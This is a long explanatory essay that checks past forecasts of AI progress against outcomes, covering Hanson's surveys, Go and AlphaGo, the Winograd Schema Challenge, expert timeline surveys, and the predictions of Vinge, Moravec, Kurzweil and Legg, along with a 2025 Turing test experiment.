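The repeat also bears on a puzzle that Katja Grace of AI Impacts had raised about Hanson's results. Researchers who were asked directly for a date mostly expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, yet Hanson's respondents estimated that only 5–10% of the distance had been covered in the past twenty. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace 2015) lists nine possible explanations. One is that a direct question prompts the inside view, in which people imagine how the project will unfold and underestimate how long it will take, while a question about past progress prompts the outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. In the 2016 survey, the direct question about HLMI and the straight-line extrapolation both gave 2056. The exact match is partly luck, since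 other wordings gave other dates. Still, it suggests that Hanson's long estimates were due more to his choice of respondents than to the form of his question.

### Objections and Hanson's replies

Hanson asked about fifteen people in conversation, at conferences and after talks, and their answers matched the guess he had already published. Grace suggested that he might somehow inspire modesty or agreement in his audience. Hanson had called from the start for a survey of senior experts in other areas. A later, larger survey gave much shorter times, even among veterans.

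A more basic problem is that nobody defined a unit of distance. Faltings and Kautz said constraint satisfaction had passed human level twenty years earlier, while Rossi put constraint reasoning, a closely related subject, at 10%. Cardie thought language research had covered 20% of the distance by 2013, and Kautz put it at 10% three years later, although he had noticed acceleration. These gaps suggest that respondents had different ideas of human ability. Grace also pointed out that people may use one scale for distance and another for acceleration. Someone who sees a field grow by the same percentage every year might call that steady progress, although it is acceleration on a linear scale.

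Hanson's conclusion applied "at current rates of progress", but the rates of 1992 to 2012 depended on rapidly growing computing power. Even at the slower pace before 2010, training compute grew about 4,000-fold in twenty years. If each 5% of the distance took another 4,000-fold increase, the remaining nineteen steps would take an increase of more than 10⁶⁸. No civilisation could build that much computing power, and evolution produced human brains with incomparably less. So either progress slows when the growth in computing ends, or later increases in computing bring more progress than earlier ones did. Someone who denies that computing power is the bottleneck can reject this argument, as Deutsch would, because he thinks that researchers lack the necessary idea. Hanson has instead counted the remaining distance in doublings of the world economy. At one every fifteen years, three centuries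 contain twenty doublings, which multiply the economy about a millionfold, far less than 10⁶⁸.

The condition in Hanson's forecast failed almost immediately. Training compute was already growing much faster by 2012, so anyone who extrapolated from the previous twenty years was assuming a rate of investment that no longer held.

In September 2019 two AI Impacts researchers asked Hanson whether he stood by the estimate. *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. He acknowledged that most researchers gave 40 or 50 years, but he did not trust their estimates because their answers were inconsistent. They gave dates about twice as far off when asked when most people would lose their jobs to machines as when asked when computers would be able to do nearly everything. He thought this was because people trust simple theories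 and neglect messy details when they think about something remote and abstract.

Hanson thinks the best guides are people who have spent decades in a field. They can look at AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and list the simplifying assumptions that made its task easier. Experience does teach this, but specialists were still surprised in speech recognition.

Hanson also argued that innovation mostly comes in small steps. Locomotives, for example, became faster and more efficient without any single jump making up much of the total gain. He conceded that AlphaGo was a jump, but no bigger than others in seventy years of computing. If human-level AI would arrive in a single leap, after an average wait of two hundred years, the chance of its arriving next year would be one in two hundred, high enough to justify preparing now. If it instead requires thousands of small advances,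 and researchers have made only a small part of them, the chance for next year is far lower.

Hanson has a personal reason for distrusting impressive demonstrations. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he recalls that as a physics student in 1983 he read about new AI programs, concluded that machines would soon exceed people at most thinking, and left for Silicon Valley. He writes that similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He put the median date for human-level AI at about 2150, was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. His median date is earlier than 2192, which is what a straight-line extrapolation from even the 10% answers of 2012 gives. One reason may be that he thought a computer emulation of a human brain slightly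 more likely to come first than an AI built from language models, and an emulation would not depend on progress in the subfields he had surveyed.

Hanson proposed judging AI progress by what the world spends on AI instead of by demonstrations. The world economy spends far more on human workers than on machines, more on machines than on computers, and far more on computers than on AI. He wrote that AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. This is a better measure than "distance" because anyone can check it. AI's share has started to rise faster with the rapid growth in AI companies' revenue, though that revenue is still tiny compared with the world's wages. *Robots took most jobs insurance* describes his scheme for insuring against mass automation. He suggested an equally checkable event for it, a fall in the share of people in the labour force from over 35% to under 10%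 in less than ten years, which has not happened.

### Video, language and grasping since then

The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Barbu, Bridge and colleagues (2012), in *Video In Sentences Out*, describe how it worked:

1. Detectors for 25 kinds of object, such as a person, a bicycle or a mailbox, searched every frame. The researchers set them to miss as little as possible, at the cost of many false alarms.
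2. A search procedure linked detections from frame to frame into the smoothest tracks, which removed most of the false alarms.
3. For each of 48 verbs, hidden Markov models like those in speech recognition estimated how well the movements fitted the verb, and which track was the doer and which the object.
4. The program filled in a template for the verb. It took colours from the pixels and chose "quickly" or "slowly" from the speed of the track.

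One sentence the program wrote was "The upright person hit the big ball." The program had a vocabulary of 118 words, and its clips averaged about 15 seconds. It wrote three sentences for each of 749 test clips, and human judges found 26.7% of the 2,247 sentences true. Only 7.9% described something important in the clip. The sentences it ranked first were true 25.5% of the time, slightly less often than the other two, so its ranking did not identify the better sentences. Hanson called the result "actually pretty impressive" given the difficulty of the problem, and by the standards of 2012 he was right.

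General-purpose models can now take in video directly and describe it in unrestricted language. In February 2024, Google showed Gemini 1.5 Pro answering questions about the plot and small details of a 44-minute silent film. These models still make mistakes, especially about fast movements, because they often sample only about one frame per second. Google's demonstration gave no percentage to compare with the 26.7%. A comparison would require judges to rate a current model's sentences about the same clips by the same rules. But programs that once covered 48 verbs have given way to models that can describe almost anything people film, without hand-written templates.

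Language allows a more direct check on the straight-line extrapolation, because two respondents gave numerical estimates for it. At Cardie's rate, the field would have covered about 33% of the distance by 2026, and at Kautz's rate 15%. Both figures seem too low given what language models can now do, even judged by the field's aims in the 1990s, such as translating, summarising and answering questions about a text. The deeper question answering that Norvig considered far off in 2014 is now an everyday use of chatbots, though people can still dispute whether the models understand what they write.

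Robotic grasping has progressed less. Third Way's *Are robots the new chatbots* describes robotics as developing more gradually than chatbots, despite considerable recent investment. Data is probably part of the reason. Developers could collect huge amounts of text and video from the internet, but there is no comparable record of what fingers feel when they grip something, so robot makers have to gather much of that data by running robots. Grasping also fits Hanson's view of intelligence as a large collection of particular skills better than language does. Warehouse robots can pick many kinds of goods out of bins, often with suction cups. But it is still much harder for a robot to find keys in a pocket by touch, the example Rodney Brooks chose in 2011, than for a language model to describe a video of someone doing it.

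## Go and the Winograd Schema Challenge

Forecasters can be wrong about when a machine will do a task, or about what doing it will show about the machine. Many experts expected the board game Go to remain beyond machines for years longer than it did, and most of their mistakes were about timing. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles, led to a mistake about what success would show. Its designers thought no program could pass without the kind of common sense that Minsky had found missing from AI.

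### Forecasts for Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround territory. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explained in *Go-bot, go* why the methods behind IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did not work for Go. A chess program searches through possible moves and replies, then judges the resulting positions largely by adding up the value of the pieces. A Go player can have more than 250 possible moves per turn, compared with about 40 in chess. A single Go stone also has little value of its own, so nobody had found a quick formula for who was ahead.

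In 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", a remark reproduced in *Notch one more for computers*. The best-known forecast came from Rémi Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of its day. In May 2014 he told Wired that a machine might need ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap, though he added that he did not like making predictions. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, gave some shorter estimates, which the table sets beside others:

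| Date | Forecaster | When a program would beat the best players |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut | In a hundred years, maybe longer |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, a designer of Deep Blue | Within ten years |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer | In four years, by extrapolation |
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom | In perhaps ten years |
| July 2014 | Schaeffer and colleagues | Eventually, with no date |
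| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling, who had largely solved a form of poker | In five years at most |

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates top human-level play to 2017. Hsu's and Bowling's forecasts were right by either date, Yamashita's was one or two years too early, and Coulom's was seven or eight years too late.

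Coulom's miss was moderately bad. If we read his ten years as the time by which a win was 50% likely, and assume the same chance in every year, his forecast implied about a 13% chance of a win within two years. But this was only one person's answer to a journalist. DeepMind's staff and others said that experts had expected a win to take another decade, and Brundage objected that nobody had surveyed those experts properly. Brundage's own counterexamples are just as selective, and he published Bowling's answer only after AlphaGo's first victory.

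### Did extrapolation do better?

Coulom had done more than anyone to speed up progress in Go. In 2006 he introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which avoids the need for a formula to judge positions. As Schaeffer and his co-authors describe it, the program repeats four steps:

1. It starts at the current position and follows a promising line of moves to the edge of the tree it has explored so far.
2. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
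3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position along that line, and discards the random moves.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time and those after move B only 54%, the program spends more time on A. In 2009 a program called Fuego used this method to beat a top professional, Chou Chun-hsun, on a small 9-by-9 board.

Go players measure strength in handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game. One amateur rank is worth about one stone. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. After programs adopted Monte Carlo tree search, the pace was at least as fast for a while. The program Zen19 climbed from 1-dan to 5-dan on an online Go server between 2009 and 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the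 game of Go*.

In March 2014, two months before Coulom's forecast, Crazy Stone beat a leading professional with a handicap of four stones. At the longer-term rate of one stone a year, it would no longer have needed a handicap in 2018. Coulom's forecast of ten years implied less than half a stone a year. He had some reason for caution, since Crazy Stone had needed the same handicap the year before, and Schaeffer and his co-authors also thought progress had slowed. Still, the longer trend gave a more accurate date than his judgement did.

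Extrapolation would also have given a better forecast than Hut's hundred years. In a 1997 contest, a program with an 11-stone handicap won two of three games against young trainee professionals, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. If the best adults were about three stones stronger than the trainees, the gap was 14 stones, and on trend, programs would have closed it around 2011. But strong players who knew the programs' weaknesses could win even when giving 25 stones or more, which would put the date at 2022 or later. Someone extrapolating carefully in 1997 would therefore have given a range well over a decade wide, but one that included the right year.

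However, extrapolation did not clearly beat every expert, because Hsu and Bowling were also right. But Hsu was wrong about the method, because he expected the kind of brute-force search that had won at chess, while AlphaGo relied heavily on learning.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two deep neural networks. One of these, the policy network, assigned a probability to each possible move in a position. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from the server where Zen19 had played. DeepMind then improved the network through reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself.

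DeepMind used positions from such self-play games to train the value network, which estimated the chance of winning from any position. This gave the program a quick way to evaluate positions, which earlier programs had lacked. During a game, the policy network directed the search towards a few plausible moves. At the end of each line of play, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game. It then played the move it had explored most often.

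In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, although Fan won two of five faster, informal games. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the program the following January in *AlphaGo*. Lee Sedol, who was to play it in March, expected to lose at most one game. Brundage extended the curve relating AlphaGo's strength to its computing power and found that more thinking time and hardware might be enough to reach Lee's level, even without better software. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, and it won 4–1. This is better evidence for extrapolation than Yamashita's forecast, because Brundage published his reasoning the day before the match and did not pick the example afterwards.

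AlphaGo had learned from far more games than any person could play, so the 2016 survey of AI researchers asked about a program limited to as much practice as a human player gets.

### How much did DeepMind's money matter?

Individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most earlier Go programs, while DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people. Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, though one from Facebook used 64 graphics processors. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors.

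The extra hardware made AlphaGo much stronger. Players' strength is often given as an Elo rating, on which a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was rated about 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone. With 280, it was rated well over 3,000, so hardware alone took it from amateur to professional strength. A programmer who waited for chips to double in power every two years would have needed sixteen years to get the same increase of about eight doublings, but DeepMind could use more chips. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) concludes that exponential growth in hardware brought only roughly linear growth in Elo rating, so faster progress required better algorithms.

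Even on a single machine with eight graphics processors, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It won 77% of its games against one of them, Crazy Stone, after giving it a four-stone handicap. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. It ran on one machine with four specialised chips, while the version that beat Lee had used 48.

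Other teams soon caught up as well. Lee (2016) described in an engineering magazine a "massive barrier" that they would have to overcome to match AlphaGo, but computer-go.info's *Past computer-computer results* shows that in July 2017 two of their programs, Zen and the Taiwanese university program CGI, each beat Chou 2–0 on the full board. Chou was the professional who had lost to Fuego in 2009.

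DeepMind's money and staff therefore probably brought the date forward by a few years. Small teams were already adding neural networks to their programs, and a new version of Zen briefly reached 7-dan in January 2016. The trend in program strength depended partly on past effort, so forecasters should have asked what would happen if a rich company joined in. Some experts had considered this. According to Brundage, game-AI experts at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo's first win generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

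### The trophy and the suitcase

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in a 2011 paper as a better test of understanding than the Turing test. His standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Asked what is too large, anyone who knows how objects fit into containers will answer the trophy. If we change "large" to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published a similar pair in 1972.

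*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains how the challenge was meant to resist statistical methods. The two sentences in each pair differ by a word that changes the correct answer, and that word is the only useful clue. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A simple rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right for only one of them and scores 50% on average.

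Levesque also ruled out pairs in which that word gives the answer away by association. For example, "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" would not qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. He also excluded pairs that grammar and word meanings alone can settle, as when only one of the two things named could be pregnant. Without these shortcuts, it seemed that a program would have to know something about the things described, such as trophies and suitcases.

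Good schemas turned out to be hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard test has only 273 sentences.

### From 58% to 90%

The only contest took place in July 2016, four months after Lee's defeat. Six programs attempted a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems, mostly from books and newspapers, and the best got 58% right. None qualified for the round with real Winograd schemas. Most teams had given their programs hand-written knowledge about the published examples, which didn't help with new ones.

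On the standard test, scores then rose quickly:

| Date | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules combined with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | A purpose-built neural language model | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | Google's BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | Facebook's RoBERTa, with extra training on similar puzzles | 90.1% |
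| 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3, without extra training | 88.3% |

In one study, people scored 92.1% on about half of these schemas. The neural systems were all language models. One way to use such a model is to replace "it" with each candidate and compare the probabilities of the resulting sentences. If "because the trophy is too large" is more probable in that context than "because the suitcase is too large", the program answers "the trophy".

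RoBERTa's extra training came from WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar puzzles written by paid online workers. To make the test harder, its creators filtered out many puzzles that a program could solve by word association. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on WinoGrande in 2019, but within about two years another model reached 91.3%, close to the human score of 94%.

### The test fell, but what did that prove?

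Kocijan and colleagues concluded that programs had largely overcome the challenge without showing general common sense. Their verdict carries some weight because two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped create the test.

They give several reasons. Despite Levesque's rules, word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that scores dropped significantly when they corrected for lax scoring, leftover clues and overlap with the training data. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for that choice. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) likewise compares the challenge to the Turing test, because both had weaknesses that a program could exploit without human-level intelligence.

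GPT-3's result is harder to dismiss, because Elazar's analysis covered models with extra training for the task, and GPT-3 had none. OpenAI found nearly half of the schemas in GPT-3's training text, but the model scored only slightly lower on the others. GPT-3 had therefore learned something from text that worked on unfamiliar schemas, whether or not it should be called common sense.

Some critics objected to the challenge before any program came close to solving it, so the verdict is not just a case of moving the goalposts after a machine succeeds. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of puzzle and make no progress on understanding. A few months later another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge with the right resources, and Vid Kocijan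 was a graduate student when he built the BERT system in the table.

Hofstadter was right that passing the test would not prove understanding, but wrong to expect that the programs that passed would rely on narrow tricks. The methods that worked were general, and larger models of the same kind went on to summarise documents, write programs and answer open questions. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that success on the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards common sense. That is logically fair, but it understates how useful the same methods were already becoming.

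Bayes' rule shows how large an error about the meaning of a pass can be. Suppose a program has a 5% chance of having common sense, and would pass the test 95% of the time if it did. If programs without common sense passed only 5% of the time, a pass would raise the chance to 50%. If they passed 80% of the time, a pass would raise it only to about 6%. Levesque's design depended on programs without common sense passing very rarely, and nobody could check that until somebody had built a program that passed without it.

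A Brier score for a forecast of when a program will pass would not reveal this mistake. Forecasters can guard against it by saying beforehand what else they expect a successful program to be able to do. Craig Boutilier, another AI researcher, raised a similar issue at a conference in 2012 when he asked the challenge's designers whether success alone would convince them that a system was intelligent.

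### Harder tests of common sense

Results on later tests are mixed. SimpleBench, from 2024, hides everyday facts inside wordy puzzles. In one, the solver does some arithmetic and must then say how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The answer is none, because they have melted. The best model at first scored about 42%, and a small group of people scored 84%. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76%.

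Models had much more trouble with video. In June 2025, researchers at Meta and elsewhere published a test of physical understanding that reuses Levesque's idea of pairs. It shows two nearly identical clips and asks the same question about both, but the correct answers differ. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so guessing between two options scores 25%. People got 93%, and the best openly available model got 40%. Newer models may do better, but the result fits an observation by Kocijan and colleagues that AI is more likely to make mistakes about a pot falling off a counter than about whether machines can be conscious.

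## Dates given before 2014 for human-level AI

A forecast that names a year is easier to check than a complaint about slow progress, as long as it is clear what should have happened by then. People who dated human-level AI before 2014 meant different things by it, from a program that passes for human in conversation to a machine that can do most jobs. Many of them gave it a 50% chance of arriving by some year between 2040 and 2050. It is too early to settle those forecasts, but we can already check some of the steps and reasons behind them.

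### Surveys from 1972 to 2013

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". He did not report a response rate or ask for probabilities. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint his results as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, one person expected it within 10 years, 17 said 20 years, 19 said 50 and 25 said more than 50.

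The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that nearly all later surveys gave shorter waits, usually thirty to forty years. This counts against the popular belief that early researchers always thought success was twenty years away. When she wrote, only the 18 most optimistic answers had proved wrong. The 19 people who chose 50 years have since been proved wrong too, unless today's language models count as having adult human-level intelligence.

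Surveys that asked for probabilities came much later. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at an AGI conference in March 2009, all but four of whom were doing AI research. The main milestone was passing the Turing test. The survey also asked when AI would perform as well as a third-grade pupil (about nine years old) and when it would do Nobel-quality science. The median year by which respondents gave a 50% chance was 2030 for third-grade performance and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

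Sandberg and Bostrom polled attendees at a machine-intelligence conference in Oxford in January 2011 (*Machine Intelligence Survey*, 2011). They asked about a machine that could replace humans "in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This is a much harder standard than the Turing test, and respondents gave later dates, especially for the year by which they saw a 90% chance of such a machine.

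Müller and Bostrom ran the largest of these surveys, between November 2012 and mid-2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The AI Impacts surveys later used the same abbreviation for a stricter standard. Müller and Bostrom approached four groups:

| Survey or group | Replies | Response rate | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
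|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, Turing test | 21 | Not reported | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 | About 41% | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
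| Müller and Bostrom: 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom: all four groups | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined medians leave out anyone who answered "never". This hardly affects the median for the 50% year, because only 4% gave that answer. But 16.5% said the chance would never reach 90%, and counting their answers as later than any date would move the median for the 90% year past 2075.

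### AGI enthusiasts and the most cited researchers

People from the AGI conferences gave 42% of the answers. Their median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, the same as for all the groups combined. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. People who work on AGI probably know the problem best, but they are also likely to have chosen the work because they thought it could succeed soon.

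The charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) considered the most cited authors the best sample available. In the other surveys, most respondents were not AI scientists, or were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or were not chosen by an objective rule. The most cited authors gave 2050 as the 50% year, ten years later than the AGI group. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) is a convenient list of such polls, but for the most cited authors it mistakenly repeats the combined figures of 2022, 2040 and 2075.

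A gap of ten years is small compared with the disagreement inside each group. The standard deviation of answers for the 50% year was 144 years in the AGI group and 110 years among the most cited authors. The two groups disagreed more about what would follow. The AGI group gave a median probability of 90% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the most cited authors gave 50%. In the AGI group, 46% thought that copying a brain into a computer might contribute most to HLMI, but none of the most cited authors did.

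*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports the same pattern in a 2018 survey of people at three conferences. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the two general conferences.

Sceptics may also have refused to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To check whether sceptics were underrepresented, they pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. The two from the most cited group gave earlier dates than that group's median. Three answers are too few to rule out underrepresentation, and the people who still refused may well have been the most sceptical.

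### Vinge's window and Moravec's retina

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, said in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if machines with more than human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years.

Vinge's main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Vinge expected the software to take longer, with many false starts. He also thought superhuman intelligence might come from computer networks, from close links between people and computers, or from biology.

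Vinge wrote that if he was wrong, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. Single processors did stop getting much faster in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept increasing total power by putting many processors on a chip, and deep learning depends on such chips. He also expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work until it caused real technological unemployment. Programs now do some skilled work, but the Danish records showed no measurable effect on pay or hours through 2024.

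In his notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept to his forecast that he would be surprised if superhuman AI arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If "surprised" means a one-in-ten chance, he put 90% on the years from 2005 to 2030, and his Brier score will be 0.81 if superhuman AI has not arrived by the end of 2030.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to calculate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued as follows:

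1. The retina of the eye detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain should take about 100 trillion instructions a second.
4. On past trends, computers that powerful would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

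Moravec checked the estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, with its special chips, had about a thirtieth of that power and played about as well as the world champion. Moravec found it plausible that a person could apply a thirtieth of their brainpower to chess. But one could have defended many other fractions, so the check is weak.

Moravec's dates moved much later before they settled. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide the necessary computing power in about ten years. By the late 1970s he expected it to take about twenty, with funding like that of the weapons laboratories. Neither project happened. His 1988 book *Mind Children* relied on falling prices instead, and predicted that a $10,000 machine would have a tenth of the computing power he later set as the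 target by about 2020 or 2030.

Moravec's forecast of computing prices was close. Grace (2015) compared the cost of computing with his graph and found them fairly consistent, with actual prices about three times as high as the graph implied. By the mid-2020s, more than 25 years after the forecast, a graphics card costing about $1,000 could do more than 100 trillion simple, low-precision operations a second, though these are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions.

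Moravec was wrong about how developers would use that power. He thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. Companies now spend far more than that to train a single model, because they can sell copies of it to millions of customers. Moravec had partly anticipated this. He expected big computers "at the factory" to learn from large training sets, and manufacturers to copy the results into many small robots.

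The largest supercomputers passed 100 trillion operations a second around 2005, and human-level AI did not follow, so hardware was not enough. But progress since 2010 has depended heavily on computing power, which fits Moravec's general view better than that of his adviser John McCarthy, who thought existing computers were already sufficient and joked that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In a 2009 Scientific American article, Moravec gave his best-known later date, 2050, for robots that rival human intelligence.

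### Kurzweil's lists and Legg's 2028

Kurzweil combined the same hardware trend with the claim that scientists would study the brain, learn its methods and copy them in software. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The book also predicted what life would be like in 2009 and 2019, which makes his record easier to check than most.

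In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He called 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute divided Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to judge them. About 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and just under half were "false" or "weakly false". Kurzweil correctly predicted that cables would start to disappear as portable computers went wireless, but he also expected people to produce most text by dictation, which did not happen.

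Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. In 2020 Armstrong had 34 volunteers judge 105 statements, and they marked more than half as plainly false. Kurzweil had expected keyboards to be rare by then, and a $4,000 computer to do 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain. The computers available at that price in 2019 were at least ten times slower.

These lists are weaker evidence about Kurzweil's 2029 date than they seem, because many of the items concern gadgets and habits, and an error about keyboards has little bearing on machine conversation. It is more useful to check the reasons he gave. Computing did become vastly cheaper, though more slowly than he expected, but the software came mostly from training networks on text, with little help from brain science. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept both of his dates, 2029 for human-level AI and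 2045 for the singularity.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has said that Kurzweil's 1999 book persuaded him that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially and that researchers would find algorithms to use them. In June 2011 he told an interviewer that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. In a blog post at the end of that year, he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a bell curve stretched towards later dates, with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. Taken literally, that distribution puts the 10% year in the early 2020s and the 90% year in the later 2030s, a much narrower range than he gave the interviewer.

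In the blog post, Legg also predicted an intermediate step, an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of them learned, and would solve simple new problems. No system clearly met that description by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato came close in May 2022. It was a single network that could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound. Legg was therefore right about the kind of system but at least two years too early.

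Legg was also right about the growth of computing and data. In interviews in 2023 and 2025, he still gave even odds for 2028, though by then he was forecasting "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. Few forecasters have kept the same date for so long, but Legg also helped build the technology he was forecasting and has a stake in its success.

### The Turing test in 2025

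In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported an experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. In each game, a human judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The 284 participants, who were students and paid online volunteers, played 1,023 games. A typical game had eight messages.

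The researchers told some of the programs to act as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the program as the human. A program that judges couldn't tell from a person would get 50%.

| Program | Told to play a character? | Picked as the human |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
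| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | No | 21% |

GPT-4.5 clearly passed by the researchers' criterion, as judges chose it over the real person almost three times out of four. The test was fairly designed because judges always compared the program directly with a person, and ELIZA's low score shows that the judges were not simply guessing. But GPT-4.5 did much worse when it wasn't given a character to play, so much of its success came from style.

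Passing a five-minute Turing test fulfils some forecasts but not others. The published question in the 2009 survey didn't specify the test's length. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), when respondents asked what "Turing test" meant, the organisers encouraged them to think of a one-hour test, because chatbots might trick judges in the five-minute version. A straight line between the survey's 10% chance by 2020 and 50% chance by 2040 gives a 20% chance by 2025. That forecast has a bad Brier score of 0.64 if the five-minute result counts, but an excellent score of 0.04 if a pass requires an hour, since nobody had shown such a pass by then.

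In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, to go to charity, that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kapor argued that people learn much of what they know through their bodies and feelings, and that judges would eventually detect a machine that lacked them. Under the rules the two men agreed in advance, three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

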